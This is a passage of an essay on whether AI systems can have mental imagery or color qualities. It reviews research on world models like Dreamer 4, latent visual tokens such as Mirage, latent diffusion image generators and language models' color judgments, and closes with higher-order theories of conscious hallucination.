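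In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe a successor, Dreamer 4, that better fits the idea of borrowing. They first train a tokenizer to compress video frames into codes and reconstruct the frames from them, often with pieces of the frames hidden, and then freeze it. A second network, the dynamics model, learns to predict the frozen codes from earlier codes and actions. Perception therefore fixes the code before any simulation begins, and the simulations can't change it.

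The dynamics model starts each new frame as random noise and cleans it up in four steps. Hafner and colleagues found that small errors accumulated when the network predicted the direction from noise to the clean code, so they have it predict the clean code itself. They also add a little noise to the past frames when the model runs, which makes it less sensitive to flaws in its own earlier output.

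To test the result, a human player attempted 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside each model's simulation of Minecraft. The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4, compared with 5 in the larger version of Oasis, a rival model, and none in Lucid-v1, another rival. However, Dreamer 4 can draw on only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed as the simulation went on. Lucid dreamers report that text and clocks change in a similar way.

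Dreamer 4 doesn't always need a recent image either. Hafner and colleagues treated 30 percent of the training videos as separate images, so that the model would learn to generate frames with nothing before them. This makes its simulations more like dreams and less like afterimages. But Dreamer 4's codes are continuous numbers, not choices from a list, so a generated code can fall between or outside the codes of real frames. A decoder will still turn such a code into a picture, so even a convincing picture doesn't prove that perception would have produced that code.

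Other recent world models, such as the one in *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), predict internal representations without learning to reconstruct the input. They are less likely than models trained to reconstruct their input to encode a tomato's color if the color doesn't help them predict anything. If a model's perceptual code contains no color, its simulations can't borrow color from that code, even if they match it perfectly.

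### Reasoning with image-like tokens

Vision-language models take in images and text but usually answer in text alone. A model asked whether two jigsaw pieces fit together has to put any intermediate reasoning into words. *Machine Mental Imagery* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents Mirage, a system meant to give such a model something like a mental image. Mirage can pause its text and produce a few latent visual tokens, which are lists of numbers that it feeds back into itself without turning them into words or pictures.

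Each training problem has a helper image, such as a maze with the correct route drawn in red arrows. The model converts each patch of this image into a code, and averaging reduces these codes to four. Training then has two main stages.

1. The model learns to produce tokens that point in nearly the same direction as the four image codes, and also learns to write the surrounding text.
2. Yang and colleagues remove the image target. The model produces its own tokens, and the only remaining goal is to write the right text after them.

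The first stage resembles how a world model learns to match its encoder. The second stage lets the tokens change in any way that improves the text, so they may or may not remain in the encoding used for images.

| Training for maze planning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning without visual tokens | 0.47 |
| Both stages | 0.58 |
| First stage only | 0.21 |
| Second stage only | 0.52 |

Mirage scores best with both stages, but the second contributes far more. Tokens trained only to match image codes made the model perform much worse than one without them. Yang and colleagues think that the first stage alone constrains the tokens too tightly. Written reasoning also lowered scores on this task. A model trained to answer directly scored 0.72, or 0.76 with visual tokens.

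Using more tokens didn't improve the image. On a related task, accuracy was between 0.86 and 0.88 with two, four or six tokens but fell to 0.75 with eight. Yang and colleagues suspect that because each token builds on the last, errors accumulate, as they do in a long simulation.

Yang and colleagues offer a two-dimensional plot as evidence that the finished tokens are still visual. In it, the tokens cluster just outside the codes for images and well away from the codes for words. This is weak evidence, partly because reducing long lists of numbers to two dimensions distorts the distances between them. Even an accurate plot would show only that the tokens are broadly image-like, much as activity in a color area shows that a hallucination has some color but not which one.

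Another of their results suggests that the tokens carry far less information than the helper images do. When they gave the model the helper image itself and trained the model to use it, accuracy on both maze tasks rose to nearly 100 percent. The model should have done about as well with Mirage's tokens if they contained the same route and it could read the route from them.

### Whether the tokens carry a picture

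Several research groups tested this in 2026 by altering the tokens. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, studied Mirage and two similar models, LVR and Monet. When they replaced all of Monet's tokens with one fixed set of numbers, its accuracy on three tests changed by no more than one percentage point. Replacing Mirage's tokens with random noise also made almost no difference. Mirage's accuracy collapsed only when they set the tokens close to zero after the second training stage, which made the model repeat itself.

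By contrast, Li and colleagues trained a model to describe its imagined changes to the image in words, and its answers depended on those descriptions. When they altered the descriptions to lead to a wrong conclusion, accuracy on one test fell from 85.9 to 22.5 percent.

In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) found that four models, including LVR and Monet, did about as well with meaningless tokens as with their own. The researchers attribute this to the training examples. In most of them, the helper image is a piece cut from the original, so the tokens contain nothing that the model can't get from the original.

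Researchers created a task in which a helper image would be useful. The model sees one Tetris-like shape and a rotated copy of it, and has to choose the picture that shows a third shape rotated in the same way. The helper image shows the rotation. They trained a model called LanteRn on this task and then changed the source of its tokens.

| Source of the tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct helper image | 0.86 |
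| The model itself | 0.33 |
| A helper image from another problem | 0.30 |
| Random noise | 0.26 |
| Guessing | 0.25 |

LanteRn had learned to use visual tokens but not to produce good ones. A version trained with meaningless placeholder tokens scored 0.34, so the second row's small advantage over guessing may have nothing to do with imagery.

Viveiros and colleagues also ran what amounts to a search for anchors. For each of 300 ordinary image problems, they looked for the helper-image code closest to the tokens a model had produced. LVR did best, but its closest code was the right one for only 3.3 percent of problems, where chance is 0.3 percent. The right code was among the ten closest for between 5.7 and 10 percent of problems, depending on the model, where chance is 3.3 percent. In the rotation task, LanteRn did no better than chance. Its tokens for different problems were also almost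 identical, with an average similarity of 0.98 on a scale where 1 means pointing in the same direction. If Ana's images of tomatoes, limes and lemons were all nearly alike, and none was closest to the fruit she meant to picture, we would hardly say that they had borrowed the color of that fruit.

These models may simply have poor tokens. In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a model whose tokens vary much more from image to image, and it was more accurate than the models they compared it with. They then blanked out the image and gave the model the tokens it had produced when the image was present.

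- With the image: 0.845
- Without the image or its tokens: 0.228
- Without the image but with its tokens: 0.276
- Share of the loss recovered: (0.276 − 0.228) / (0.845 − 0.228) ≈ 7.8 percent

This comes close to testing whether the tokens could do what perception does, and they do very little of it. Guo and colleagues warn that the estimate is imprecise because few examples were suitable. But they also moved tokens from one problem to another, and the model gave the transplanted tokens' answer less often than it would have by guessing.

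The tokens can still improve accuracy without containing a picture. Guo and colleagues looked at questions that a model answered correctly only with its tokens. For most versions of two of the three methods they studied, keeping just the markers that open and close the block of tokens preserved 78 to 100 percent of those correct answers. The markers may lead the model to process the image more selectively, which would be closer to paying attention than to imagining.

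Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Imagery That Matters*, explain why training allows this. The first stage checks whether the tokens resemble an image code, but not whether the model uses them. The second checks only the text, which a model can get right while ignoring the tokens. Luo and colleagues compared removing Mirage's tokens with removing its written reasoning, using a measure on which 1 means the change had no effect on the model's confidence in its answer. Removing the tokens scored 0.87, and removing the text scored 0.59. The difference nearly vanished when they instead replaced the tokens or text with those from another problem (0.94 and 0.92), so this version of the test is less informative.

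Their remedy, AnchorSim, trains a model to make different predictions when its visual information is hidden. It raised average accuracy on nine tests by 13.5 points over the original model, and tampering with the tokens now affected the answers. This shows that the tokens can influence the answers, but they need not be images to do so, since a model could meet the new requirement by using them to store the word "left".

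*CALR* (2026) draws a similar distinction, requiring both that the answer rely on the latent states and that those states carry the reasoning. Borrowing requires, more specifically, that the states carry visual features in the code the model uses for seeing.

Some results are more encouraging, though none tests this directly. *Visual Latents Know More Than They Say* (2026) found that LVR makes almost no use of its tokens, but that adjusting them while the model works on a problem makes them influence the answer and focus on relevant parts of the image. Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, closed off every route from the image to the answer except one latent state. Their model still scored 81.2 percent on a test of fine visual detail, while LVR and Monet fell to about 36 percent under the same restriction. But their model repeatedly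 draws on the image as it forms the state, and accuracy fell by 12 points when they retrained it without this step, so forming the state is more like looking at a tomato for a long time than remembering one.

*TTE-Flash* (2026) comes closest to showing that the tokens contain pictures. Its researchers trained a decoder to turn a model's latent tokens into images, and the images matched the captions given to the model. However, because the decoder was trained on those tokens, it could have learned to draw a typical red car even if they contained only the concept of a red car. A decoder trained only on the codes of seen images would be a better test.

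### Two meanings of "hallucination"

Ana's hallucinations are sensory-like states. In AI, "hallucination" usually means false or unsupported output, whatever state produced it. A chatbot that invents a book title has hallucinated in this looser sense, but the error is no evidence that it pictured a book.

Errors about images are easier to confuse with perceptual hallucinations. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed ten vision-language models pictures of familiar objects with an essential part removed. The models tended to report the missing part as visible, sometimes even after an external tool had indicated that it was absent. Expectations may be changing how the object appears, as with the gray banana that looks yellow. Or the model may represent the picture correctly and then write what is usually true of such objects, which would produce the same answer.

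Models also describe images they were never given. *MIRAGE* (2026), which is unrelated to the system called Mirage, tested models on visual questions without supplying the pictures. The models often described a picture that would support their answer, and these descriptions showed no noticeable differences from those they gave of real images. Mentioning the name of the test that a question came from made the models significantly more accurate, which suggests that they had learned patterns in the questions.

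The fact that these models describe a scene with no scene in front of them doesn't show that they hallucinate in Ana's sense, since people can also describe a picture they have never seen. If a teacher asks what color the car in the photograph is, a student who has lost the photograph may guess "red" and add some convincing details. We can tell from his description that he knows about cars and teachers, but we would need other evidence to find out whether he pictured a car.

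*Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image, labels those that seem not to depend on it, and tests whether the labels can be recovered from the model's internal states. A successful probe could help users spot unreliable answers, but it would not by itself show that the model has an image-like state, because the probe might be detecting guessing.

World models provide the opposite case. When DreamerV3 simulates a maze to train its actor, it is in states that normally come from images, but no image is present and it makes no false report. These states resemble perceptual hallucinations more than a chatbot's invented book does, although nobody would call them a malfunction. Sometimes a world model hallucinates in both senses, producing wrong output from a simulated visual state. For example, Hafner and colleagues say that earlier Minecraft models "hallucinate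 structures that the player never built".

### Applying the four rules

The four rules for giving Ana's dream a place in her quality space lead to different verdicts about these systems.

| Rule | World models | Latent visual tokens | Descriptions of absent images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type | Largely met, since training matches predicted states to encoded ones | A target in Mirage's first stage, then abandoned | No evidence |
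| Judged similarity | Can't be applied, since these models report no comparisons | Reports could come from the text | Reports look the same with or without an image |
| Shared code | Likely, but color needs its own test | Weak or absent in the matching tests | Needs a test of internal states |
| Counterfactual | Some support from actors that learn in simulation | Little support, since the tokens barely replace a missing image | No evidence |

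World models have the best claim to borrowing. The judged-similarity rule is the least useful, since a model trained on human writing can say that its imagined red is like the red of a tomato because people say such things. Ana's reports may also draw on what she has read, but experiments on imagery give hers some support.

A cross-decoding experiment on a world model could settle much of the question about shared codes. Researchers would show the model objects of many colors, varying their shapes, positions and lighting, and train a classifier to read the color from the encoder's states. They would then turn off the camera and have the model simulate opening one of two boxes. The model would have learned earlier that the left box holds a red ball and the right one a green ball, but it would have received no recent images of either ball. If the classifier could read the correct color from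 the simulated states, the model would be reusing its code for seen color and not just retaining the last image.

Accuracy has to be compared with chance here, as it does with brain recordings. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct people's mental images from brain activity, measures the share of above-chance performance that remains when going from vision to imagery. If the classifier were right 90 percent of the time for seen balls and 70 percent for simulated ones, with chance at 50, the share would be (70 − 50) / (90 − 50), or half. The review also reports that classifiers carry over from seeing to imagining most reliably for high-level features. A world model might likewise preserve "ball" much better than "red", so researchers should report the two separately.

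To test for finer distinctions than red versus green, researchers could fill a row of boxes with balls that run from red to orange in small steps. The simulated states should keep the order of the seen ones, and each should be closest to the seen state for the same shade. This result would supply both the relations between shades and the anchors that tie each simulated state to a particular shade.

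A classifier might still find a pattern that the system never uses. So the researchers should also train an actor to press a button when it sees a red ball, using only states from the encoder, and then give it simulated states instead. If the actor presses the button for simulated red balls but not for simulated orange ones, the simulated states can be used to tell colors apart as perceptual states are. DreamerV3's actors already show that learning can transfer from simulated states to encoded ones. This experiment would test transfer in the other direction, for color.

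The same test is harder to run on latent visual tokens, because the model could pass by using words instead. Researchers could ask it to imagine a tomato after its color has shifted slightly to one of two shades that people would both call "red", so that the word wouldn't identify the shade. They would then delete the text and the original image, keep only the tokens, and ask the model to pick the matching shade from two samples. Current models would probably fail, given how little the tokens in Guo and colleagues' experiment recovered, but success would be much better evidence of a mental image than any description the model could give.

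## Image generators and text-only language models

DreamerV3 goes without camera images only for short stretches. An image generator working from a written prompt receives no images while it runs, and a text-only language model has never received any. If either system's states have places in a perceptual quality space, they don't have them because of a present or recent stimulus.

### How noise becomes a picture

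Most current image generators use latent diffusion or a closely related method. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) described latent diffusion in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. The first two steps below train the model, and the last two generate an image.

1. An autoencoder learns from images. Its encoder compresses each image into a much smaller grid of numbers, the code, and its decoder tries to rebuild the image from the code. The autoencoder then stays fixed.
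2. A second network, the denoiser, learns from the codes of captioned images. The training procedure adds random noise to each code, and the denoiser learns to predict that noise from the noisy code and the caption.
3. To make a picture, the system starts from a grid of pure noise. The denoiser predicts the noise in it, given the prompt, and the system removes some of what the denoiser predicted. It repeats this many times.
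4. The decoder turns the finished code into a picture in a single pass.

The noisy code in step 2 is √a × (clean code) + √(1 − a) × (noise), where a falls from 1 to 0 as the share of noise grows. Suppose one number in the code for a tomato is 2, a is 0.36 and the noise is −0.5. The denoiser receives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.8. If it predicts noise of −0.4, its squared error is 0.01, and we can estimate the clean number as (0.8 + 0.32) / 0.6 ≈ 1.87.

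Step 3 starts from static, so there is no clean code to recover. The denoiser still predicts noise, as if the static were a badly damaged picture of whatever the prompt describes. The prompt influences this prediction through cross-attention, which lets each part of the code draw on the words most relevant to it, so "red" can affect the patch becoming a tomato more than the patch becoming a table.

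### Which part tells red from green

The encoder is the only part of the generator that takes in images, and it gives different colors different codes. In *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models*, Arias, Solà and colleagues (2025) passed 300 plain-colored images through the encoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator. Three dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variation among the codes. One roughly followed brightness, and the other two arranged the hues in a circle.

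Plain patches are unusual inputs for a network trained on photographs. Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, used natural images instead and found a brightness direction and two opponent-color directions in the autoencoders of five generators. Adding a constant to one channel of a code changed the color of the decoded image. Larger constants also altered its edges and textures, so these codes don't fully separate color from shape.

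It is less clear that the encoder *discriminates* red from green. An encoder that computes with exact numbers hardly has just noticeable differences (JNDs), because it can give different codes to two reds that differ by one unit on a screen, a difference Ana couldn't see. This type of encoder adds some random variation to its codes, so we could artificially define two colors as one JND apart when the variation just fails to hide their difference. But training puts so little weight on preserving this variation that these JNDs would probably be far smaller than Ana's. The encoder also doesn't do anything with the difference between red and green, so something else has to use it.

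The denoiser can be used to match an image to a caption. In *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025) turned three versions of Stable Diffusion into classifiers. They encoded an image, added noise, had the denoiser predict the noise under each of several captions, and chose the caption with the smallest error. If the error is 0.11 with "a red tomato" and 0.14 with "a green tomato", the classifier labels the tomato red.

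Across 33 tasks, these classifiers often did better on spatial relations than CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, but they were poor at counting. They did well on images made by the same generator and much worse on images from other generators. The newest version was the best at composing pictures, but it classified less accurately than its predecessors (39 percent against 43). Evidently, a model that can produce a kind of scene can't necessarily recognize it in a photograph.

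Still, the counterfactual rule for borrowing applies unusually clearly here. We can test whether the denoiser would help to discriminate red things if some were present by giving the same network an encoded photograph. The same-type rule also has some support, because the denoiser was trained on noisy codes from real images, and a half-finished code in step 3 is meant to be the same sort of thing. So the best candidate for a perceiver is the encoder and denoiser together, even though the encoder is not used when the system works from a prompt.

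### The picture and the state behind it

The finished picture shows a red tomato, but that is not evidence of red* in the generator. The picture is a stimulus for Ana if she looks at the screen, as a printed photograph would be, and nobody credits the printer with mental qualities. Any red* in the generator would have to belong to the code or to the activity of the denoiser.

We can read the color of a code without decoding it. Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Color Subspace*, used the encoder of the image generator FLUX.1 to encode plain images of six hues, black and white. They then worked out the color of any other code from its position among these eight. For finished codes, the readings differed from the colors in the pictures by about 7 to 12 units on a standard scale of color difference. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color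 Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, put one just-noticeable difference (JND) at about 2.3 such units, so the readings were off by roughly three to five JNDs. Some of the error may arise because Pach and colleagues modeled the space as a simple double cone.

The researchers also changed the color of pictures by shifting a half-finished code toward the color they wanted. Without the shift, 9 percent of pictures from prompts that didn't mention color happened to have that color. The shift raised the figure to 72 percent, close to the 79 percent they got by naming the color in the prompt.

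This is a better anchor than anything researchers have for the color of a dream. A code that began as noise ends up near the encoder's code for the same color in a real image, and moving it changes the result. However, the match is partly built in, because the decoder learned to turn the encoder's codes back into images. A code that it turns into a red picture is therefore likely to resemble the encoder's codes for red pictures. This training constrains the denoiser's own activity less.

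That activity can vary without changing the picture. In *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, Ranka and Chopra (2026) tested six denoising networks on 35 color illusions, in which two physically identical patches look different to people because of their surroundings. All six networks responded differently to the two patches at certain inner layers. Networks trained only to classify images showed weaker effects.

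In the network Ranka and Chopra studied most closely, switching off 140 units at one layer reduced the difference at a later layer by 44 percent, compared with about 5 percent for random units. When they chose the units using other images, the reduction was typically closer to 22 percent. But when they copied the activity produced by the illusion into the network as it processed an image without the illusion, the output didn't measurably change.

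So a picture is an incomplete record of the state that produced it, and two generators could make identical pictures from different states. The extra activity may or may not resemble how the patches look to people. It matched a model of human brightness perception for some gray illusions, but not for the color illusions, which the model wasn't designed to cover. The networks were also processing images in this experiment, so it concerns something closer to seeing than to imagining.

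### Whether training images count as past perception

Ana can dream of a tomato in red* because she can see red things, or once could. The generator's closest equivalent to this past experience is its training. Each training image caused a code, and training adjusted the autoencoder whenever the code lost information the decoder needed. This process looks quite like perception, because it makes states preserve the differences among present stimuli.

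Training also resembles evolution, in that it adjusts the network slightly after each batch of images, and the network need not retain anything about a particular tomato. Santamaria and colleagues trace the color axes to the statistics of natural images. The responses of the eye's three types of cone to natural scenes overlap considerably, and the most compact way to record them uses one brightness axis and two opponent axes, much as the early stages of human color vision do. The same statistics could explain how Ana's visual system evolved, but we don't say that she perceived what her ancestors saw. This explanation accounts for the shape of the color space whether or not the system ever perceived anything.

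Whether training was perception doesn't matter much while the generator still has its encoder. A lifelong dreamer with working eyes can have red* without ever having used them, because the capacity to see is enough, and a generator with its encoder has something like that capacity. If engineers delete the encoder to save memory, the generator will still make exactly the same pictures from prompts. But it is now like someone who has lost their sight and still dreams in color if its training was perception, and like a creature that never had eyes if training only caused its structure.

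A second invented case shows what the images contribute besides structure. Suppose engineers swap the red and green values in every training image but leave the captions unchanged, so that green tomatoes are still described as red. An encoder could learn to give each swapped image the same code that the original encoder gave the unswapped one. The denoiser receives only codes and captions, so it could be identical in the two systems. Yet the same denoiser state would correspond to red images in one system and green images in the other.

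For a quality-space theorist like Rosenthal, nothing in the denoiser alone can make its state red* rather than green*, because the encoder is what links that state to stimuli. A structuralist such as Lyre can reply that the two denoisers have the same quality, if they have any, and that only its usual cause differs. What we should say about language models, which have structure but no image encoder, depends on which view is right.

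### Color judgments learned from words

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked three GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colors, tones, flavors and other stimuli. The prompts described each stimulus in text and included three human ratings as examples. The researchers averaged ten model ratings per pair and compared the averages with people's ratings. The best model's correlation with the human ratings was 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for both loudness and color, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the timbre of instruments. Multidimensional scaling of the model's ratings arranged the colors in the familiar color wheel and the pitches in a spiral, with notes an octave apart close together.

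Two sets of color similarities can correlate highly just because the broad categories agree, with every red closer to other reds than to the greens. Kawakita and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, used a stricter test with 93 colors. Their procedure ignored the color labels and looked for the pairing between the two sets that best preserved the distances between colors. The researchers then used the labels to check how many colors had been matched correctly. Guessing would match about 1 percent.

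| Compared with people who have typical color vision | Correlation | Colors matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB, a standard model of perceived color | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB, the values sent to a screen | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red–green color blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4's ratings put 85 of the 93 colors in the right places. This supports the suggestion that the full color space is irregular enough for relations alone to identify each color. It also shows that GPT-4 was not simply calculating distances in one of the two standard color models.

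But the result is weak evidence about what can be learned from words. GPT-4's training included images. GPT-3.5, which learned only from text, matched 11 colors, though when it was wrong, it tended to choose a similar color. Both studies also presented colors as hex codes, such as FF0000, which specify how much red, green and blue light a screen should emit. These codes describe the stimulus physically, and far more exactly than the word "red" does. Marjieh and colleagues note, however, that GPT-4's advantage over the other models was no greater for color than for pitch, which suggests that better training on text explains much of it.

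More recently, Loyola and colleagues took color descriptions that people had written, such as "dark green", and compared the similarities among a model's internal states with distances in LAB. On their scale, 0 means no agreement and 1 means the same pattern. In samples of 122 English descriptions, five text-only models scored between 0.20 and 0.26 at their best layer, usually one of the first, and between 0.08 and 0.17 at the last. Descriptions that contained a basic color word scored 0.31 to 0.41, while those without one, such as "dull teal", scored 0.10 or lower.

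A simple classifier could still tell warm colors from cool ones with 96.7 percent accuracy using one model's states. Here too, a classifier can succeed at a two-way choice even when the distances match poorly.

Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a geometry of color language, not of color perception. The low scores may exaggerate the gap between the models and people, because LAB matched human judgments poorly in the label-free comparison, so a model could differ from LAB and still resemble human judgment. The models were also fairly small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers examined their internal states, not their considered answers. Training on images does seem to help. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) reports that, of sixteen networks compared, CLIP, which learned from images and captions, came closest to the fine detail of human color similarity judgments.

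The evidence on other sensory knowledge is mixed. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that larger GPT models mostly followed human patterns when rating how strongly a word involves each sense. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) found that models usually matched human word ratings less closely for perceptual features than for other features.

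### Asking a language model to imagine

Pylyshyn thought that people who form an image are working out what they would see. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave text-only models nearly the same task. They took 1,024 captions from Wikipedia and asked a model to imagine seeing what each caption described, asked it to imagine hearing it, or gave neither instruction. The model wrote about 100 words, and they averaged its internal states over the whole passage.

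They then compared these states with those of a vision network that had learned only from images and was shown the captioned pictures. For each caption, they listed the ten other captions with the most similar states. They did the same for each picture, then counted how many of the ten items a caption's list shared with its picture's list. If three of the ten match, the score is 0.3.

The instruction to see raised the overlap with the vision network and lowered the overlap with a network for sounds. The instruction to hear did the opposite. Larger models showed stronger effects. When a model answered yes-or-no questions about pictures from their captions, asking it for visual imagery also raised its accuracy, though only from 64.8 to 67.1 percent.

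The overlap depends mostly on the passage that the model writes. When Wang and colleagues measured the states before any writing, the instructions lowered the overlap. The overlap also fell when they removed the sensory words from the finished passages. Adding random visual words to a caption didn't raise it, so the model has to produce details that suit the scene. One caption described a Thai dish of fried rice in an omelette. Without the instruction, its neighbors included a species of lizard and a cultural center in South Korea. When the model was given the instruction, it described the ingredients, and the neighbors were other dishes.

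That is an improvement in what the states represent, but we can't infer from food lying close to food whether crimson lies close to scarlet. The word "perceive" in the title is too strong for the experiment, since the results are consistent with a model that retrieves facts about how things look and writes them down.

In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) adapted a task that psychologists have thought people can do only with mental images. In one of the original items, you imagine a capital D, rotate it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. McCarty and Morales used 12 of the original items and wrote 48 new ones, which were very unlikely to be in the models' training data. One hundred people each did 15 items without drawing. The two researchers and other people graded every answer from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the intended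 figure.

| Who or what answered | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, generating an image at each step | 2.77 |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 VL (images and text) | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 (text only) | 1.58 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 clearly beat the human average. o3's lead was less certain because it didn't meet the significance threshold McCarty and Morales set to correct for multiple comparisons. Written reasoning helped a great deal, but generating pictures made o3 perform worse, perhaps because image generators are bad at combining parts exactly.

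McCarty and Morales suggest that the models have a kind of visual imagery that may consist of language-like descriptions. A model can solve the umbrella item that way. The D can be centered at (0, 0), with its straight side around (−1, 0) and its curve around (1, 0). Turning a figure 90 degrees to the left sends each point (x, y) to (−y, x), so the straight side moves to (0, −1), at the bottom, and the curve to (0, 1), at the top. The D is now a dome, and a dome with a hook under it is an umbrella. The model can work this out without using anything that looks like an umbrella.

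The best models may also have been trained on images, and the model that clearly wasn't did worst. So the scores are poor evidence that language alone is enough for the task, but better evidence that the task doesn't require a picture. The human results also suggest that it doesn't, since the one participant who reported no imagery had the fifth-highest score and vividness of imagery didn't predict performance.

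### Whether the right structure is enough

If a future text-only model judged colors exactly as Ana does, it might have a quality space derived from perception, an accurate description of one, or just a pattern in people's word use that happens to have the same structure.

The argument that a text-only language model has these qualities starts from Clark's and Lyre's idea that a quality is defined by its relations to other qualities. The model's state for orange would be more like its state for red than its state for green, and so on for every other color. Kawakita and colleagues' matching suggests that such relations are almost enough to identify each color. If being orange* consists only in having these relations, it is hard to see why the model would need visual input.

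But a spreadsheet of Ana's similarity ratings has all the same relations, and no one would say that it has orange*. The structuralist can answer that numbers in a spreadsheet don't do anything, whereas the model's states cause its answers. That is a reasonable distinction, but some of Marmor's students who were blind from birth had a good grasp of how colors are related, and their knowledge caused their answers too. If such a student with perfect knowledge of the order of the colors would still lack red*, then a text-only model with the same knowledge could lack it too. Structuralists can accept this, because the test that Fink and colleagues propose rules out brain activity that lacks the right structure but doesn't imply that having the structure is enough.

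Rosenthal's method gives a more direct reason to deny that the model has Ana's quality space. The stimuli that a text-only model discriminates are strings of characters. It can distinguish FF0000 from FE0000, two reds that look the same to Ana, and "gray" from "grey", which name the same color. A space built from what the model can tell apart would be a space of strings, with neighbors and distances quite unlike those of the colors. The human-like structure appears only when we ask the model to judge the colors that the strings stand for, and those judgments are about a quality space that belongs to other creatures.

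"Description" is therefore the best word for what the strongest models have learned about color from text. It is a worse fit for the internal geometry that Loyola and colleagues measured, which seems to follow the use of color words more closely than the look of colors and may not describe a perceptual space at all. "Borrowing" fits neither, because a text-only model has no color perception of its own to borrow from. The color discriminations of the people who wrote the text shaped their words, but learning from those words isn't a way of perceiving color, just as reading a guidebook to Lisbon isn't a way of visiting the city.

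A good enough description might still let someone who suddenly gained sight point to the red things, though Marmor thought her students' knowledge could not. Someone who knew the whole structure of similarities between colors could in principle work out which things were red by finding the one way of assigning color names that fits it, much as you can pick out a stranger at a station from a careful description. At least the first time, they would be inferring which things were red rather than recognizing them.

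Engineers could run a version of this experiment with a vision-language model, which is often built by attaching an image encoder to an already trained language model and training the two to work together. They could use only black-and-white images for this training, then show the model colored patches and have it match them to color words using only the similarities among the patches. Success would mean that the structure learned from words already had positions for the colors. It would also let the model discriminate colors for the first time, so that a later state without an image could draw on a perceptual space.

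## When an internally generated state is conscious, and how it is told from perception

On Rosenthal's view, even if Ana's dream has red*, it is conscious only if she also has a higher-order thought that she is seeing something red. Consciousness alone does not make the tomato seem real to her, because her waking image of a tomato is also conscious and she rarely mistakes it for a real one.

### Thoughts about states that don't exist

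An experience of red can lack a red object, and on the higher-order theory it can also lack a sensory state.

| | Something red is present | Ana has a state with red* | Ana thinks that she is seeing red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing a tomato | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hallucination that borrows red* | No | Yes | Yes |
| Higher-order thought without a target | No | No | Yes |
| Unconscious image | No | Yes | No |

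Borrowing can explain the hallucination and the unconscious image, but not the thought without a target.

Josh Weisberg and Rosenthal hold that, for Ana, having a thought without a target would be just like seeing red. Their reason is clearest in a case Joseph Levine raised against the theory. Suppose Ana has a state with red* but thinks she is seeing green. If her experience is like seeing red, the thought seems to have no effect, and if it is like seeing green, red* seems to have none. Rosenthal's *Misrepresentation and Mental appearance* (2018) answers that it is like seeing green, but that red* can still prime later responses and change reaction times. If the thought alone determines what the experience is like, it should do so even without a sensory state.

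Ned Block argues that this makes the theory incoherent.

1. A state is conscious only if the person is aware of being in it.
2. When the thought has no target, the state that Ana is aware of being in doesn't exist.
3. A state that doesn't exist can't be conscious.
4. Yet her experience is just like seeing red, so she must be in some conscious state.

The only candidate left is the higher-order thought. But Ana isn't aware of having that thought, so by step 1 it isn't conscious either.

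Some defenders reply that a thought without a target could never form, because it needs feedback from a sensory state. Weisberg and Rosenthal recognize that this doesn't answer the objection, since we can still ask what the theory implies about such a thought. They reject step 3 instead, arguing that Ana can be aware of a state that doesn't exist, just as Macbeth is in some sense aware of a dagger that isn't there. Rosenthal adds that Ana's thought is about herself, and she does exist. She is wrong about one of her properties, much as someone can see a green table as brown.

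Rosenthal can avoid the apparent contradiction of a conscious state that doesn't exist, because he needs only the claim that it seems to Ana that she is in a certain state. The drawback is that nothing in the case has red*. Ana's experience is reddish only because she takes herself to have a reddish state. Block would say that this leaves out the experience. As the blog post *phenomenally hot* explains, Block distinguishes a modest higher-order theory, which explains only what it is to be aware of one's states, from an ambitious one, which is also meant to explain what experience is like. Weisberg (2011) admits to abusing Block's notion of what experience is like, but argues that his own notion is the one that matters.

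Ana doesn't have a separate word for every shade, so it is unclear how a thought could represent crimson rather than scarlet. Weisberg and Rosenthal suggest that she uses comparative concepts such as "darker than".

Showing that such thoughts occur is harder. Rosenthal cites dental patients who feel pain during drilling although an anesthetic or a missing nerve makes pain impossible. Once they learn that they are probably feeling vibration and fear, they feel those instead when the drilling resumes, though they still remember the earlier sensation as pain. This is good evidence that people can be wrong about their sensations, but these patients do have a sensation, which they mistake for pain.

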